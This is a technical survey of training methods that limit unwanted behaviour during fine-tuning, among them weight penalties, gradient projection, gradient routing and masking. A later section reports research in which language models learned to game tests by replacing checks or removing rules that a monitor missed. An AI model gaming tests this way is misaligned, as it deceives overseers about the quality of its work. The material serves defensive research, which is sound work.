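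The same reasoning wouldn't justify dropping the penalty when the reward is easy to exploit or when the data come from another model.

### Penalties on the weights

The simplest penalty on weights is the squared (L2) distance from their starting values:

L = L(new task) + (λ/2) · Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is weight i and θᵢ⁰ is its value before fine-tuning. (Ordinary weight decay pulls weights towards zero instead.)

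In the three-weight model, an L2 penalty of strength 1 gives 0.5 for arithmetic (output 1) and 0.67 for pirate speech (output 2). Pirate speech is stronger because two weights, b and c, both contribute to it. Changing output 2 from 0 to 1 requires each of them to move by only 0.5, for a penalty of 0.25, while the same change in output 1 requires weight a to move by 1, for a penalty of 0.5. If Soligo and co-authors are right that broad misalignment needs a smaller weight change than narrow misalignment, an L2 penalty could favour broad misalignment for the same reason.

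Penalising only some of the weights may accomplish nothing. A penalty on b alone, however strong, still leaves output 2 at 1, because b returns to 0 and c rises to 1.

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) gives each weight its own penalty, based on how much the weight matters for an earlier task. James Kirkpatrick and co-authors introduced it in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), where they compare the penalty to a spring that anchors each weight to its old value. They note that springs of equal strength are too restrictive: the network remembers the old task but fails to learn the new one. *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) writes the EWC loss as

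L = L(new task) + Σ (λ/2) · Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²,

where θᵢ* is the weight's value after the old task and Fᵢ is its importance.

The importance values come from an approximation of the KL divergence. When the weights have just finished the old task, the divergence from the old model is zero. This is its minimum, so its first derivatives are also zero. For a small change Δ in the weights, the leading term is therefore the second-order one:

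KL(π₀‖π) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ.

F is the Fisher information matrix. Its entry for weights i and j is the product of the derivatives of log π(y) with respect to those weights, averaged over prompts from the old task and the old model's answers. A large model has too many pairs of weights to store the full matrix, so EWC keeps only the diagonal entries, Fᵢ, the average squared derivatives.

EWC can badly underestimate how much a model's behaviour has changed after a large change in its weights. For example, suppose a model has a single weight, w, and gives the second of two answers a probability of p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). Its Fisher value is p(1 − p), which is 0.09 when p is 0.1. If w increases from there by 0.5, EWC's approximation gives a divergence of 0.011, close to the true value of 0.013. If w increases by 3 instead, the approximation gives 0.41, but the true value is 0.77.

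Dropping the off-diagonal entries causes another error. In the three-weight model, raising b by 1 and lowering c by 1 leaves both outputs unchanged. The full Fisher matrix gives a penalty of 0 for this change, but the diagonal version gives 1. All the diagonal entries are 1 in this model, so EWC reduces to the plain L2 penalty.

The importance values can also be too low. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (2026) attributes this to vanishing gradients and proposes reversing the network's raw scores when estimating importance. In the one-weight model, gradients can vanish when the model is almost certain of an answer. At p = 0.999, the Fisher value is only 0.001, so EWC barely protects that answer.

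Luo and colleagues' method, Continual Policy Optimization, keeps a set of protected weights and penalises the absolute size of any later change in them. After each task, it expands the set to include the weights that moved most, which avoids computing the Fisher matrix. Luo and colleagues justify this with a calculation in which weights with larger Fisher values tend to move more during training, though the relationship also depends on factors that vary between weights.

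On the same five tasks, the 4-billion-parameter model trained this way had a final accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO alone. Protecting the same number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2%. Penalizing squared changes instead of absolute ones gave 57.4%, possibly because a squared penalty tolerates small changes in many weights.

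## Gradient: removing conflicting or unwanted directions

When a loss has two terms, such as a task loss and a KL penalty, its gradient is the sum of their gradients. If these point in roughly opposite directions, they partly cancel, and the larger one mostly determines the update. Gradient surgery computes the gradients separately and changes their directions before adding them.

Researchers developed methods for removing conflicting directions from the gradient so that they could train one network on several tasks. Some now use these methods to preserve a language model's safety training during fine-tuning. A related idea is to delete the direction of a single unwanted concept, such as pirate speech, from the gradient.

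### Conflict between tasks

Let g₁ and g₂ be the parameter gradients of two tasks. An SGD step on the first task alone moves the weights by −η · g₁, where η is the learning rate, and changes the second task's loss by about

−η · ⟨g₁, g₂⟩.

If the inner product ⟨g₁, g₂⟩ is negative, this change is positive, so a step that helps the first task harms the second. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, define this as a conflict. Their method, PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), works as follows:

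1. Compute the gradient of each task separately.
2. Compare one task's gradient, gᵢ, with the original gradient gⱼ of every other task, in random order. Whenever the inner product is negative, replace gᵢ with gᵢ − (⟨gᵢ, gⱼ⟩ / ‖gⱼ‖²) · gⱼ.
3. Repeat step 2 for each task.
4. Add up the resulting gradients and pass the sum to the optimiser.

The replacement in step 2 is a projection that removes the part of gᵢ along gⱼ, leaving a gradient perpendicular to gⱼ.

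Suppose two losses have gradients g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), whose inner product is −1. Their ordinary sum is (0, 1). PCGrad changes g₁ to (0.5, 0.5) and g₂ to (0, 1), which add up to (0.5, 1.5). With a learning rate of 0.1, both steps lower the second loss by about 0.1. The ordinary step leaves the first loss almost unchanged, while the PCGrad step lowers it by about 0.05.

Yu and colleagues point out that conflict between gradients isn't harmful by itself, because a small enough step along their ordinary sum still lowers the total loss. They expect trouble when one gradient is also much longer than the other and the loss curves sharply. A step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other more, than expected from the gradients alone. They prove that PCGrad reaches a lower total loss after one step if the conflict, the curvature and the learning rate are all large enough. In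 their reinforcement learning experiments, it improved performance by more than 30 percentage points.

PCGrad can also stop too early. Suppose two tasks train only output 2 (pirate speech) of the three-weight model, one with a target of 1 and the other with a target of 0. The first step raises output 2 from 0 to 0.2. The two gradients then point in exactly opposite directions, so PCGrad reduces both to zero and training stops at 0.2, whereas summing the gradients as usual would bring the output to 0.5. Yu and colleagues consider this unlikely because random batches rarely give exactly opposite gradients.

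With three or more tasks, removing a conflict with one task can create a conflict with another, so the result depends on the order in which the tasks are compared. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) also objects that PCGrad has no clear objective at each step, which makes it hard to analyse.

Two related methods do have one. MGDA (the multiple-gradient descent algorithm) takes the shortest vector that is a weighted average of the task gradients. In the example, this vector is (0.2, 0.4), and it lowers both losses equally. CAGrad (conflict-averse gradient descent) searches within a set distance of the average gradient for the direction that most improves the task that improves least.

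### The challenge from weighted sums

In 2022, two groups tested whether such methods improve on simply adding up the losses.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, minimized the plain sum of the task losses and added standard techniques against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. They compared this with PCGrad, MGDA and several other methods, and none consistently beat it in image classification or reinforcement learning. They also noticed that several earlier papers had reported results on the validation data instead of a separate test set, which makes it easier to overfit.

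In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) tuned the task weights instead. They trained models to translate English into two languages at once and varied the share of French from 10% to 90%. The results formed a trade-off curve, along which one language could improve only if the other got worse. When French was paired with Chinese or German, the results of PCGrad, MGDA and the other specialized methods all fell on this curve, so a weighted sum with suitable weights could match each of them.

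The arithmetic of PCGrad helps explain this. Its step is a weighted sum of the original gradients. In the example, the step (0.5, 1.5) equals 2g₁ + 1.5g₂. PCGrad recalculates the weights at every step, but Xin and colleagues found that they barely changed in most runs.

For French with Romanian, which had far less training data, a fixed 30:70 mix gave the best test results on both languages. The special methods ended up weighting the two languages nearly equally and did significantly worse.

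The special methods are also slower, because they need a separate gradient for each task. In the translation experiments, training speed fell from about 12 steps per second to 5. A model four times as deep, trained on a weighted sum, ran at about the same speed and translated both languages better.

Xin and colleagues attribute some of the earlier gains to poorly tuned baselines. Trying only three learning rates produced six to seven times as much variation in results as changing the random seed, so running several seeds can make a difference look far more reliable than it is.

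Kurin and colleagues think the special methods get their results mainly by reducing overfitting, which techniques that need less computation can also do. Xin and colleagues think the methods just pick different points on the same trade-off curve, and the Romanian result casts doubt on the methods' ability to prevent overfitting. Under either explanation, a new method needs to beat a well-tuned weighted sum before anyone can credit the projection.

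### Preserving safety during fine-tuning

In the newer uses in language models, one task takes priority over the other. A company that fine-tunes its model on a customer's data wants the model to keep refusing harmful requests, even if some of the data teach it to answer them. The company therefore has reason to change only the gradient from the customer's data.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, do this with a small set of trusted safety examples. If the user gradient conflicts with the gradient from the safety examples, they project out the conflicting part. They then add the safety gradient:

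g = g′(user) + ρ · g(safety),

where g′(user) is the projected user gradient and ρ is a constant, normally 1. The safety loss is the forward KL from the original model, measured on the safety examples.

In the three-weight model, suppose the user data contain the pirate passage and the safety data give output 2 a target of 0. The first step raises output 2 to 0.2. From then on the gradients conflict, so the projection removes the user gradient's effect on b and c, and the safety gradient brings output 2 back towards 0. Arithmetic (output 1) still rises to 1. An ordinary weighted sum with the same ρ would leave output 2 at 0.5, and reducing it to 0.01 would require a ρ of 99.

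Yi and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model, on 1,000 examples of a sentiment-classification task, replacing some with harmful questions and answers. The table shows how often, as a percentage, a safety classifier flagged the model's answers to harmful prompts as unsafe. SafeInstr mixes safety examples into the user data. PTST leaves out the safety system prompt during fine-tuning and restores it afterwards.

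| Method | 5% harmful data | 15% harmful data | 25% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 34.9% | 53.0% | 53.8% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 24.2% | 37.5% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 13.6% | 19.7% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 4.3% | 4.2% |

SafeGrad produced unsafe answers 4.02% of the time, averaged over five levels of harmful data, compared with 49.36% for ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94.29% to 93.71%. SafeGrad used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary fine-tuning.

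It's unclear how much of this protection comes from the projection. The cosine between the user and safety gradients was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 with 25% and −0.16 with only harmful data. At a cosine of −0.05, projection shortens the user gradient by about 0.1%. Written as a weighted sum, the SafeGrad step during a conflict is

g = g(user) + (ρ + |⟨g(user), g(safety)⟩| / ‖g(safety)‖²) · g(safety).

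When the cosine between the two gradients is −0.05, the projection raises the weight on safety from 1 to just 1.05 if they are equally long, but to 6 if the user gradient is 100 times longer. The projection could matter a lot when the safety gradient is short. It must be short early in training, because the KL divergence from the original model starts at its minimum.

The choice of safety loss also made a large difference. With ten safety examples, 4.6% of answers were unsafe under the KL loss, compared with 31.5% under a standard next-token loss on refusals.

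The comparison with SafeInstr doesn't isolate the effect of the projection either. At 20% harmful data, SafeInstr gave 32.7% unsafe answers and SafeGrad with the next-token loss gave 11.7%. But SafeInstr mixed about 100 safety examples into 1,000 user examples, while SafeGrad used a separate batch of safety examples at every step. None of the five baselines is a tuned weighted sum of the same two losses, which is the comparison needed to address the 2022 criticism.

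Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) partly answer that criticism in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They varied the relative weights of the safety loss and the task loss while fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on four kinds of task. The range of weights that gave acceptable results differed between tasks, and some ranges barely overlapped. Tuned weights may still be enough, but a company that fine-tunes models for many customers might have to tune them again for each one.

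Their own method, safety-preserving fine-tuning, removes several directions at once. At each step, it computes a safety gradient from a single example, in which the model refuses to explain how to bypass safety checks. If this gradient conflicts with the task gradient, the method arranges both as matrices, G(safety) and G(task), matching the network's weight matrices. Singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into directions ranked by strength, gives the strongest directions of G(safety). With these as the columns of a matrix U, the new task gradient is

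G(task) − U Uᵀ G(task).

A few directions are enough because safety gradients are concentrated in them. In Llama, the top ten directions accounted for 85% of the squared size of the safety gradient, compared with 45% for mathematics and 35% for code. Removing about ten directions therefore leaves most of the task gradient intact.

After five passes over 100 harmful examples, Llama complied with 95.5% of harmful requests without protection and 1.9% with it, close to the 1.5% before fine-tuning. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on mathematics, it scored 84.7% with protection and 84.9% without. Mistral, another open model, became safer during protected training on mathematics, and its compliance with harmful requests fell from 23.6% to 1.8%. This is possibly because the method removes directions only when the gradients conflict, so it leaves steps that improve safety unchanged.

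The harmful-data test lasted only about ten updates, since it made five passes over 100 examples with a batch size of 64. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far the safety loss can drift under plain SGD, but they trained with AdamW, which can turn a projected gradient back into a conflicting one. For example, the projected gradient (0.5, 0.5) is at right angles to the safety gradient (−1, 1), but if the optimiser enlarges the first component tenfold, the result, (5, 0.5), conflicts with the safety gradient again.

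### Projecting out an unwanted concept

The safety methods recompute the gradient they protect at every step. A developer could instead choose a fixed direction for an unwanted concept and remove it from every gradient. In an essay for Goodfire, McGrath claims that a model eventually gets around this kind of deletion if the data require it to learn the concept. He reports no experiment to support this, and Goodfire has a competing approach of its own.

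In the three-weight model, setting the gradient of b to zero ends the same way as a strong penalty on b alone, with output 2 at 1, learned through c. The deletion only slows the learning: after ten steps, output 2 is at 0.65 instead of 0.89. Removing the direction that covers b and c together would keep output 2 at 0. A projection can therefore work if it covers every route to the behaviour, but in a large network nobody has a list of those routes. (Gradient masking takes another approach and gives the behaviour a designated place to develop.)

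Grant and colleagues tested a version of this idea in their work on inoculation prompts. McGrath is a co-author, so the test isn't an independent check of his claim. The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with LoRA for one pass over 4,681 "evil" answers. They found a direction for the trait by subtracting the model's average activations on non-evil answers from its average activations on evil ones.

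They then changed the activation gradient along this direction, at every token and after each of the network's 28 blocks. Let g be the negative activation gradient, the direction in which training pushes an activation, let v be the evil direction with length 1, and let s = ⟨g, v⟩. They tried three changes:

- Removing the component replaces g with g − s · v.
- Forcing it against the trait replaces g with g − s · v − |s| · v.
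- Forcing it towards the trait replaces g with g − s · v + |s| · v.

If s is 0.3, the component along v becomes 0, −0.3 and 0.3 respectively. The table gives the resulting evil scores, which another language model assigned on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Change to the gradient along the evil direction | No defence | Preventative steering | Inoculation prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0 | 23.6 | 1.2 |
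| Removed | 89.6 | 43.2 | 1.1 |
| Forced against the trait | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Forced towards the trait | 96.1 | 91.5 | 90.7 |

Removing the component had almost no effect on a model without another defence. Reversing it nearly eliminated the trait, while the same changes along a random direction made little difference. Forcing the component towards the trait produced an evil score of 97.7 even when the training data were harmless. The sign of the component therefore affects what the model learns.

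The result fits McGrath's claim, but it doesn't establish that the model learned a new way to express evil. Training changes activations through the weights, and changing a weight to alter one activation usually alters many others. The activations may therefore still have shifted along the evil direction after the researchers removed it from the gradient, and the trait could have developed in the usual way.

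Removal failed here but worked for Zhang and colleagues, who removed about ten directions from the parameter gradient of each weight matrix and recalculated those directions at every step. Grant and colleagues removed one fixed direction from the activation gradient. The data and the length of training also differed, so it's unclear from these two experiments which difference mattered.

Forcing the component against the trait also made the model less coherent. After one pass over the evil data, its coherence score was 81.8, compared with 89.4 after ordinary training. Forcing the component towards the trait lowered the score to 31.0.

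When Grant and colleagues kept forcing the component against the trait for three passes, the training loss first fell to 2.03 and then rose to 7.61. In ordinary training, some tokens push an activation one way and some the other, and these pushes weaken as the model fits the data. Forcing the sign makes every token push in the same direction at every step, so the changes keep accumulating. The model's average activation along the evil direction went from −22.8 to −859.8, whereas ordinary training on the evil data moved it only to −16.8. The model trained with the forced sign scored 0 on both evil and coherence.

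## Gradient: choosing which weights an example may change

Projecting a concept out of the gradient fails if the network can learn the concept in another way. Gradient masking lets the network learn the unwanted behaviour, but only in a designated set of weights, which developers delete after training.

Suppose pirate passages in the three-weight model are allowed to change only c, and a learns arithmetic from other passages. Output 2 (pirate speech) still rises to 1, with b at 0 and c at 1, and deleting c returns the output to 0. The route through b stays unused because c already removes the error.

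### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, describe the general method:

1. Label the training data, for example as forget data and retain data.
2. During the backward pass, multiply the gradient by a mask that depends on the label, so that forget data mainly change a designated region of the network.
3. After training, delete that region.

If g̃(v) is the masked gradient of the loss with respect to a value v inside the network, then for each example

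g̃(v) = Σᵤ αᵤᵥ · g̃(u) · ∂u/∂v,

where the sum covers every value u that the network computes directly from v. If every α is 1, this is the ordinary chain rule. Setting an α to 0 blocks the path from u back to v for that example. The forward pass stays the same, so the designated region contributes to predictions on all the data.

In their largest experiment, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion parameters on web text and picked 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "DNA" and "vaccine". They routed the gradients from these tokens to 80 units in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those units raised the loss by 1.69 on text about biological threats, but by 1.94 on ordinary web text.

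The researchers repaired the model with 32 training steps on web text, then retrained it on two biothreat documents to see how easily the knowledge came back. After this, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biothreat text, compared with 0.03 on web text. Excluding the 20 chosen tokens from the calculation only reduced the biothreat figure to 0.17, so the deletion had affected more than the labelled words.

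They saw something similar when they routed only the token "California" to a single dimension of a model's representation. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that dimension also included "Oregon" and "Sacramento", which they had not routed.

### Selective Gradient Masking

*Beyond Data Filtering* refines the method for pretraining. Each layer of a language model has attention heads, which move information between tokens, and hidden units, which process each token separately. In a model with 254 million parameters, the researchers reserved one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every layer for forget data. They called the weights of these parts the forget weights and all others the retain weights. Training then depends on the label:

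| Data | Forward pass | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled forget data | Ordinary | Forget weights only |
| Labelled retain data | Forget weights set to 0 | Retain weights only |
| Unlabelled data | Ordinary | All |

Most of the data can stay unlabelled. In the 254-million-parameter model, only a random 10% of the retain data received the second treatment.

Switching off the forget weights on retain data trains the model to work without them. Suppose the three-weight model also trains on plain arithmetic passages, which have a target of 0 for output 2 and may change b but not c. If c stays on during the plain passages, the pirate passages raise c to bring b + c to 1 while the plain passages lower b to bring the same sum to 0, so the two weights move apart without limit. If c is off during the plain passages, b settles at 0 and c at 1. The conflict would be milder in a large network,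 which can distinguish the two kinds of passage.

Cloud and colleagues mask activation gradients, whereas Selective Gradient Masking zeroes parameter gradients. A chain of two weights shows the difference. If h = w₁ · x and o = w₂ · h, then

∂L/∂w₂ = ∂L/∂o · h and ∂L/∂w₁ = ∂L/∂h · x.

Zeroing the activation gradient ∂L/∂h freezes w₁, the weights into the masked units, but not w₂, the weights out of them, so forget data can still change w₂. It also changes the gradients of earlier layers. Zeroing the gradients of w₁ and w₂ instead freezes both without this side effect.

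In a comparison on Wikipedia text, the model with masked activation gradients learned slowly. Its final losses were about the same as those a model trained on filtered data had reached 20% of the way through training.

### Absorption

Deleting the designated weights can also remove what a model learned from unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues call the proposed explanation "absorption". Labelled examples create useful features in the designated region, and those features also help predict related unlabelled examples. This lowers the error, so the model is less likely to learn the same thing elsewhere.

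In the three-weight model, suppose 90% of the pirate passages are labelled and change only c, while the other 10% are unlabelled and change both b and c. The average gradient of b is then a tenth of that of c, so b moves a tenth as far. Training ends with b = 0.09 and c = 0.91, and deleting c leaves output 2 at 0.09. If a filter is used instead and misses the same 10%, training on those passages eventually brings output 2 to 1.

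The example simplifies real training in two ways. First, real training stops earlier. After ten steps with a learning rate of 0.1, output 2 would be 0.18 with filtering and 0.06 with masking. Second, weights b and c do the same job, so whatever c learns from labelled passages helps equally with unlabelled ones. In a real network, a feature learned from one set of examples may be little help with another.

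*Beyond Data Filtering* measures the effect in models trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget data. Leakage is the amount of Spanish an ordinary model would need to match what the masked model still knows after deletion, divided by the amount of unlabelled Spanish in the masked model's training data. Filtering has a leakage of 100% by definition. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, a masked model with 64 million parameters retained as much as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish was unlabelled, and smaller models leaked more.

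These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.09 in the example, because leakage is measured in training data, while the 0.09 measures behaviour. A model learns fastest from its first tokens in a new language, so a leakage of 0.7% can leave the model with more than 0.7% of the ability.

A further experiment by Cloud and colleagues supports their explanation. They trained models on stories and labelled only some of the forget data. Masking then removed more of the targeted ability than filtering did, but it also weakened the remaining abilities somewhat. A rival method, which sends forget and retain data through separate modules, failed unless every forget story had a label. It did not use its forget module to predict unlabelled stories, so the module could not absorb anything from them.

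### Masking compared with filtering

If the labels are perfect, filtering is hard to improve on. In the bilingual experiment, masking removed almost as much Spanish as perfect filtering but had a higher loss on English. With only 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, masking removed more Spanish than filtering at any given level of English performance. Masking also slowed learning, and the masked model ended with roughly the English loss that the filtered model had reached after 80% of training.

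The Wikipedia experiment used real labels from an automatic classifier. The researchers trained models with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. A weak filter dropped biology articles, and a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table shows how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss.

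| Method | Biology | Neighbouring sciences | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

On biology, the masked model performed like an ordinary model trained with 1% of the compute, while the filtered models performed like one trained with about 5%. The masked model retained more knowledge of neighbouring sciences than the strictly filtered model, but much less than the weakly filtered one. The negative numbers arise because the filtered models used the saved compute to train on more general text.

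Masking did not clearly make the model more resistant to fine-tuning than filtering did. When fine-tuned on an equal mix of biology and other text, the masked model and the strictly filtered one each needed 92 million biology tokens to match an unfiltered model's biology loss. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and a model treated with RMU after pretraining needed 13 million. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first than that of a weakly filtered model with the same general ability, so some of the biology knowledge was probably removed only superficially.

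Active suppression may resist fine-tuning better than either method. Glarou and Jaggi pretrained on filtered data but, at regular intervals, took a step that raised the loss on medical documents. In their largest model, undoing this took 20 times as much fine-tuning as undoing document filtering alone. They did not test gradient masking.

### One model with several removable parts

Masking gives a developer two models from one training run, one before the deletion and one after, while filtering gives only one. A company could offer the full version to vetted researchers and the reduced version to everyone else.

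Strict masking is poorly suited to building a model that knows a subject well until the weights for that subject are deleted. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, the Wikipedia model was bad at biology even before deletion, because its few forget weights had to learn the subject almost alone. Its biology loss matched that of an ordinary model trained with 15% of the compute. Enlarging the forget part and letting biology text change some shared weights raised this figure to 70%. It also raised the figure after deletion from 1% to 12%, which means that more knowledge of biology survived.

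*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) makes this compromise adjustable. The method adds a small module to each layer for every restricted subject. Data on a subject always update that subject's module, but update the shared weights only with a set probability. Raising this probability makes the full model more capable, but more knowledge of the subject remains after its module is deleted.

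An 800-million-parameter model was trained on general text and code, with separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. In the main setup, the probability was one half. Deleting a module still removed about as much knowledge of its subject as filtering that subject out of the training data, and the resulting model resisted fine-tuning about equally well. When some of the data lacked labels, deletion removed far more than filtering. A single training run replaced five separately filtered models, and deletion matched filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

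### Moving knowledge in a trained model

These methods have to start at the beginning of pretraining, before the knowledge spreads through the network. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) tried to move that knowledge afterwards in mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of these models contains many small networks (experts), and a router sends each token to a few of them.

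Their method copies the experts that respond more to hazardous text than to general text and weakens the originals. In further training, hazardous text updates only the copies, while general text updates only the original experts, with the copies switched off. Extra loss terms train the router to send hazardous text to the copies and general text elsewhere. The developers then delete the copies and apply a light round of RMU, because some hazardous knowledge remains in the original experts and in shared weights that this training never changes.

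In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a 35-billion-parameter model, deletion lowered accuracy on biothreat questions by 48.4 percentage points and changed a general knowledge score by less than 3 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised biothreat accuracy from 32.4% to 42.8%. In a model treated only with RMU, accuracy rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original 83.2%.

But in Jin and colleagues' procedure, developers restore the copies for this fine-tuning and delete them again before release. The result therefore applies to a company that continues to train its own model. An attacker who fine-tunes the released version would start without the copies.

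### Reinforcement learning with an unreliable monitor

In reinforcement learning, labels usually come from a monitor that flags suspicious answers. If training penalises flagged answers, the model can learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor only to choose which weights change.

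The method freezes the original model and adds two small sets of trainable weights, one permanent and one temporary, which is later deleted. Unflagged answers update both sets. Flagged answers update only the temporary set, with twice the usual gradient. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would be reinforced less strongly than unflagged cheating, and the monitor would again act like a penalty. The method also trains the permanent set alone on problems that offer no chance to cheat.

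Adam can undo the masking, as it can undo other changes in gradient size. In the absorption example, the gradient of b is always a tenth of the gradient of c, so Adam would move both weights at the same speed and leave b at 0.5 instead of 0.09. Ward and colleagues avoid this by calculating Adam's measure of gradient size from the unmasked gradients, which would bring b back to 0.09.

In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B had to combine given numbers to reach a target, and it returned a solution and the test that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, which the monitor detected, or by removing the rule that each number must be used once, which the monitor did not detect. With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of its answers. With masking, it cheated on up to 38% of problems before deletion and 1.6% afterwards,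 below the 4.7% at the start. The share of problems it solved without cheating was also about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

This isn't good evidence for absorption, because the undetected kinds of cheating never became common during training. Replacing the test already earned full reward, so training did little to push the model toward anything else. In some experiments with a much smaller model, undetected cheating did continue throughout training, and deletion still removed most of it.

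Ward and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons. The removable weights may make undetected cheating more likely, so that each example causes a smaller update, as in inoculation prompting. Or those weights may receive a larger share of each update, which is what Ward and colleagues mean by absorption. The three-weight example shows only the first effect, since every unlabelled passage changes b and c equally.

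The evidence for the second effect is mixed. In the bilingual experiment from *Beyond Data Filtering*, unlabelled Spanish text changed the forget weights more, relative to their size, than the retain weights. Ward and colleagues saw no separation this strong in exploratory tests.

They also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on recorded programming sessions, half of which contained cheating, and labelled only a fifth of the cheating sessions. When a prompt told the finished model to cheat on 99 new tasks, it never did. The original model and one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30% of them. Deletion leaves the frozen original plus the permanent weights, and the original cheats when prompted, so the permanent weights must have changed how the model responds to the prompt. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating. Each result comes from a single training run.

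### Where masking falls short

The deleted part has to be in the right place and large enough to hold the unwanted behaviour, and the rest of the network has to work without it. Cloud and colleagues found that their results were sensitive to the choice of data, region and mask. Useful skills can also end up in the removable weights, since unlabelled data update them too. And if a model in reinforcement learning cheats on every problem, it produces no honest answers for the permanent weights to learn from. Ward and colleagues describe a sorting task where this happened and a reward penalty did slightly better.

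Abilities that depend on the same parts of a network are harder to separate. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is ordinary biology, and Cloud and colleagues accept that removing the weapons knowledge may necessarily damage the biology. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) studies this problem in six models with 254 million parameters, trained with Selective Gradient Masking for between 0% and 100% of the steps to vary how much the forget and retain knowledge overlapped. Later unlearning did more collateral damage in the models with more overlap.

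Masking tolerates missing labels better than filtering does, but the labelled examples still have to resemble the unlabelled ones. The bilingual experiment left Spanish stories unlabelled at random, and Ward and colleagues chose their labelled programming sessions at random. Real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of example, and these may have less in common with the examples they catch.

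The leakage measurements stop at 64 million parameters, far below the size at which models have dangerous abilities. Experiments on larger models show that deletion can work, but not that leakage keeps falling as models grow.

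## Update: limits on how the weights move

Masking and projection change the gradient, but the optimiser then turns that gradient into a weight update, and an adaptive optimiser can undo part of the change. Developers can also intervene on the update itself by limiting how far the weights move or in which directions.

### Why Adam ignores the scale of a gradient

Adam's update for a weight is −η · m / (√v + ε). If the weight's current gradient is g, the two running averages become

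m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²,

where β₁ and β₂ (often 0.9 and 0.999) set how slowly older gradients fade.

Suppose a method multiplies every gradient of this weight by a positive constant k, starting with the first step. Then m becomes km, v becomes k²v and √v becomes k√v, so the update is

−η · km / (k√v + ε) = −η · m / (√v + ε/k).

Multiplying the gradient by a constant changes Adam's update only through the stabilising term ε. With a typical ε of 10⁻⁸, scaling the gradient by 0.1 has the same effect as raising ε to 10⁻⁷, which matters only for weights with extremely small gradients. *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime* (2026) writes Adam without its averages as g / (ε + |g|), which is close to 1 or −1 when |g| is much larger than ε.

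In the three-weight model, suppose a method scales the gradients of b and c by 0.1. Under SGD, each step then removes 2% of the remaining error in output 2 (pirate speech) instead of 20%. After ten steps, output 2 is at 0.18 instead of 0.89, while output 1 (arithmetic) is at 0.65 either way. Under Adam, the scaling doesn't change how b and c move.

If the scaling starts mid-training, Adam takes a while to cancel it, because v still reflects the earlier, larger gradients. For a weight with a constant gradient and β₂ = 0.999, scaling the gradient by 0.1 first cuts the update to about a tenth of its former size. The update recovers to 16% after 1,000 steps and 78% after 5,000.

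Adam cancels only a factor that scales a parameter's whole gradient. Down-weighting one example among many therefore still works, because it reduces that example's contribution to each gradient relative to the others.

### AdamW

Adam also distorts penalties on the weights. An L2 penalty of strength λ adds λw to the gradient of a weight w, and Adam divides this term by √v along with the rest of the gradient. For example, suppose two weights both equal 1 and λ = 0.01. Their gradients from the data average zero, but have a typical size of 10 for one weight and 0.1 for the other. The penalty then pulls the first weight towards zero by about 0.001η per step and the second by about 0.1η, a hundredfold difference even though the weights are equal.

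AdamW applies the pull separately. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *UP-MOPD*, a paper on training one model to imitate several specialised ones, write its update as

−η · m / (√v + ε) − ηλw.

Both weights now shrink by the same proportion, ηλ, at every step. A penalty that pulls weights towards their values before fine-tuning has the same problem, and applying the pull after Adam has processed the gradient fixes it too.

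### Limits on the size of a step

Gradient clipping shortens a gradient that exceeds a maximum length c:

g ← g · min(1, c / ‖g‖).

If the gradient's norm is clipped to at most c, an SGD step with learning rate η can be no longer than ηc. Under Adam, scaling down every gradient by the same factor would change almost nothing, so clipping mainly protects against the occasional batch with an unusually large gradient.

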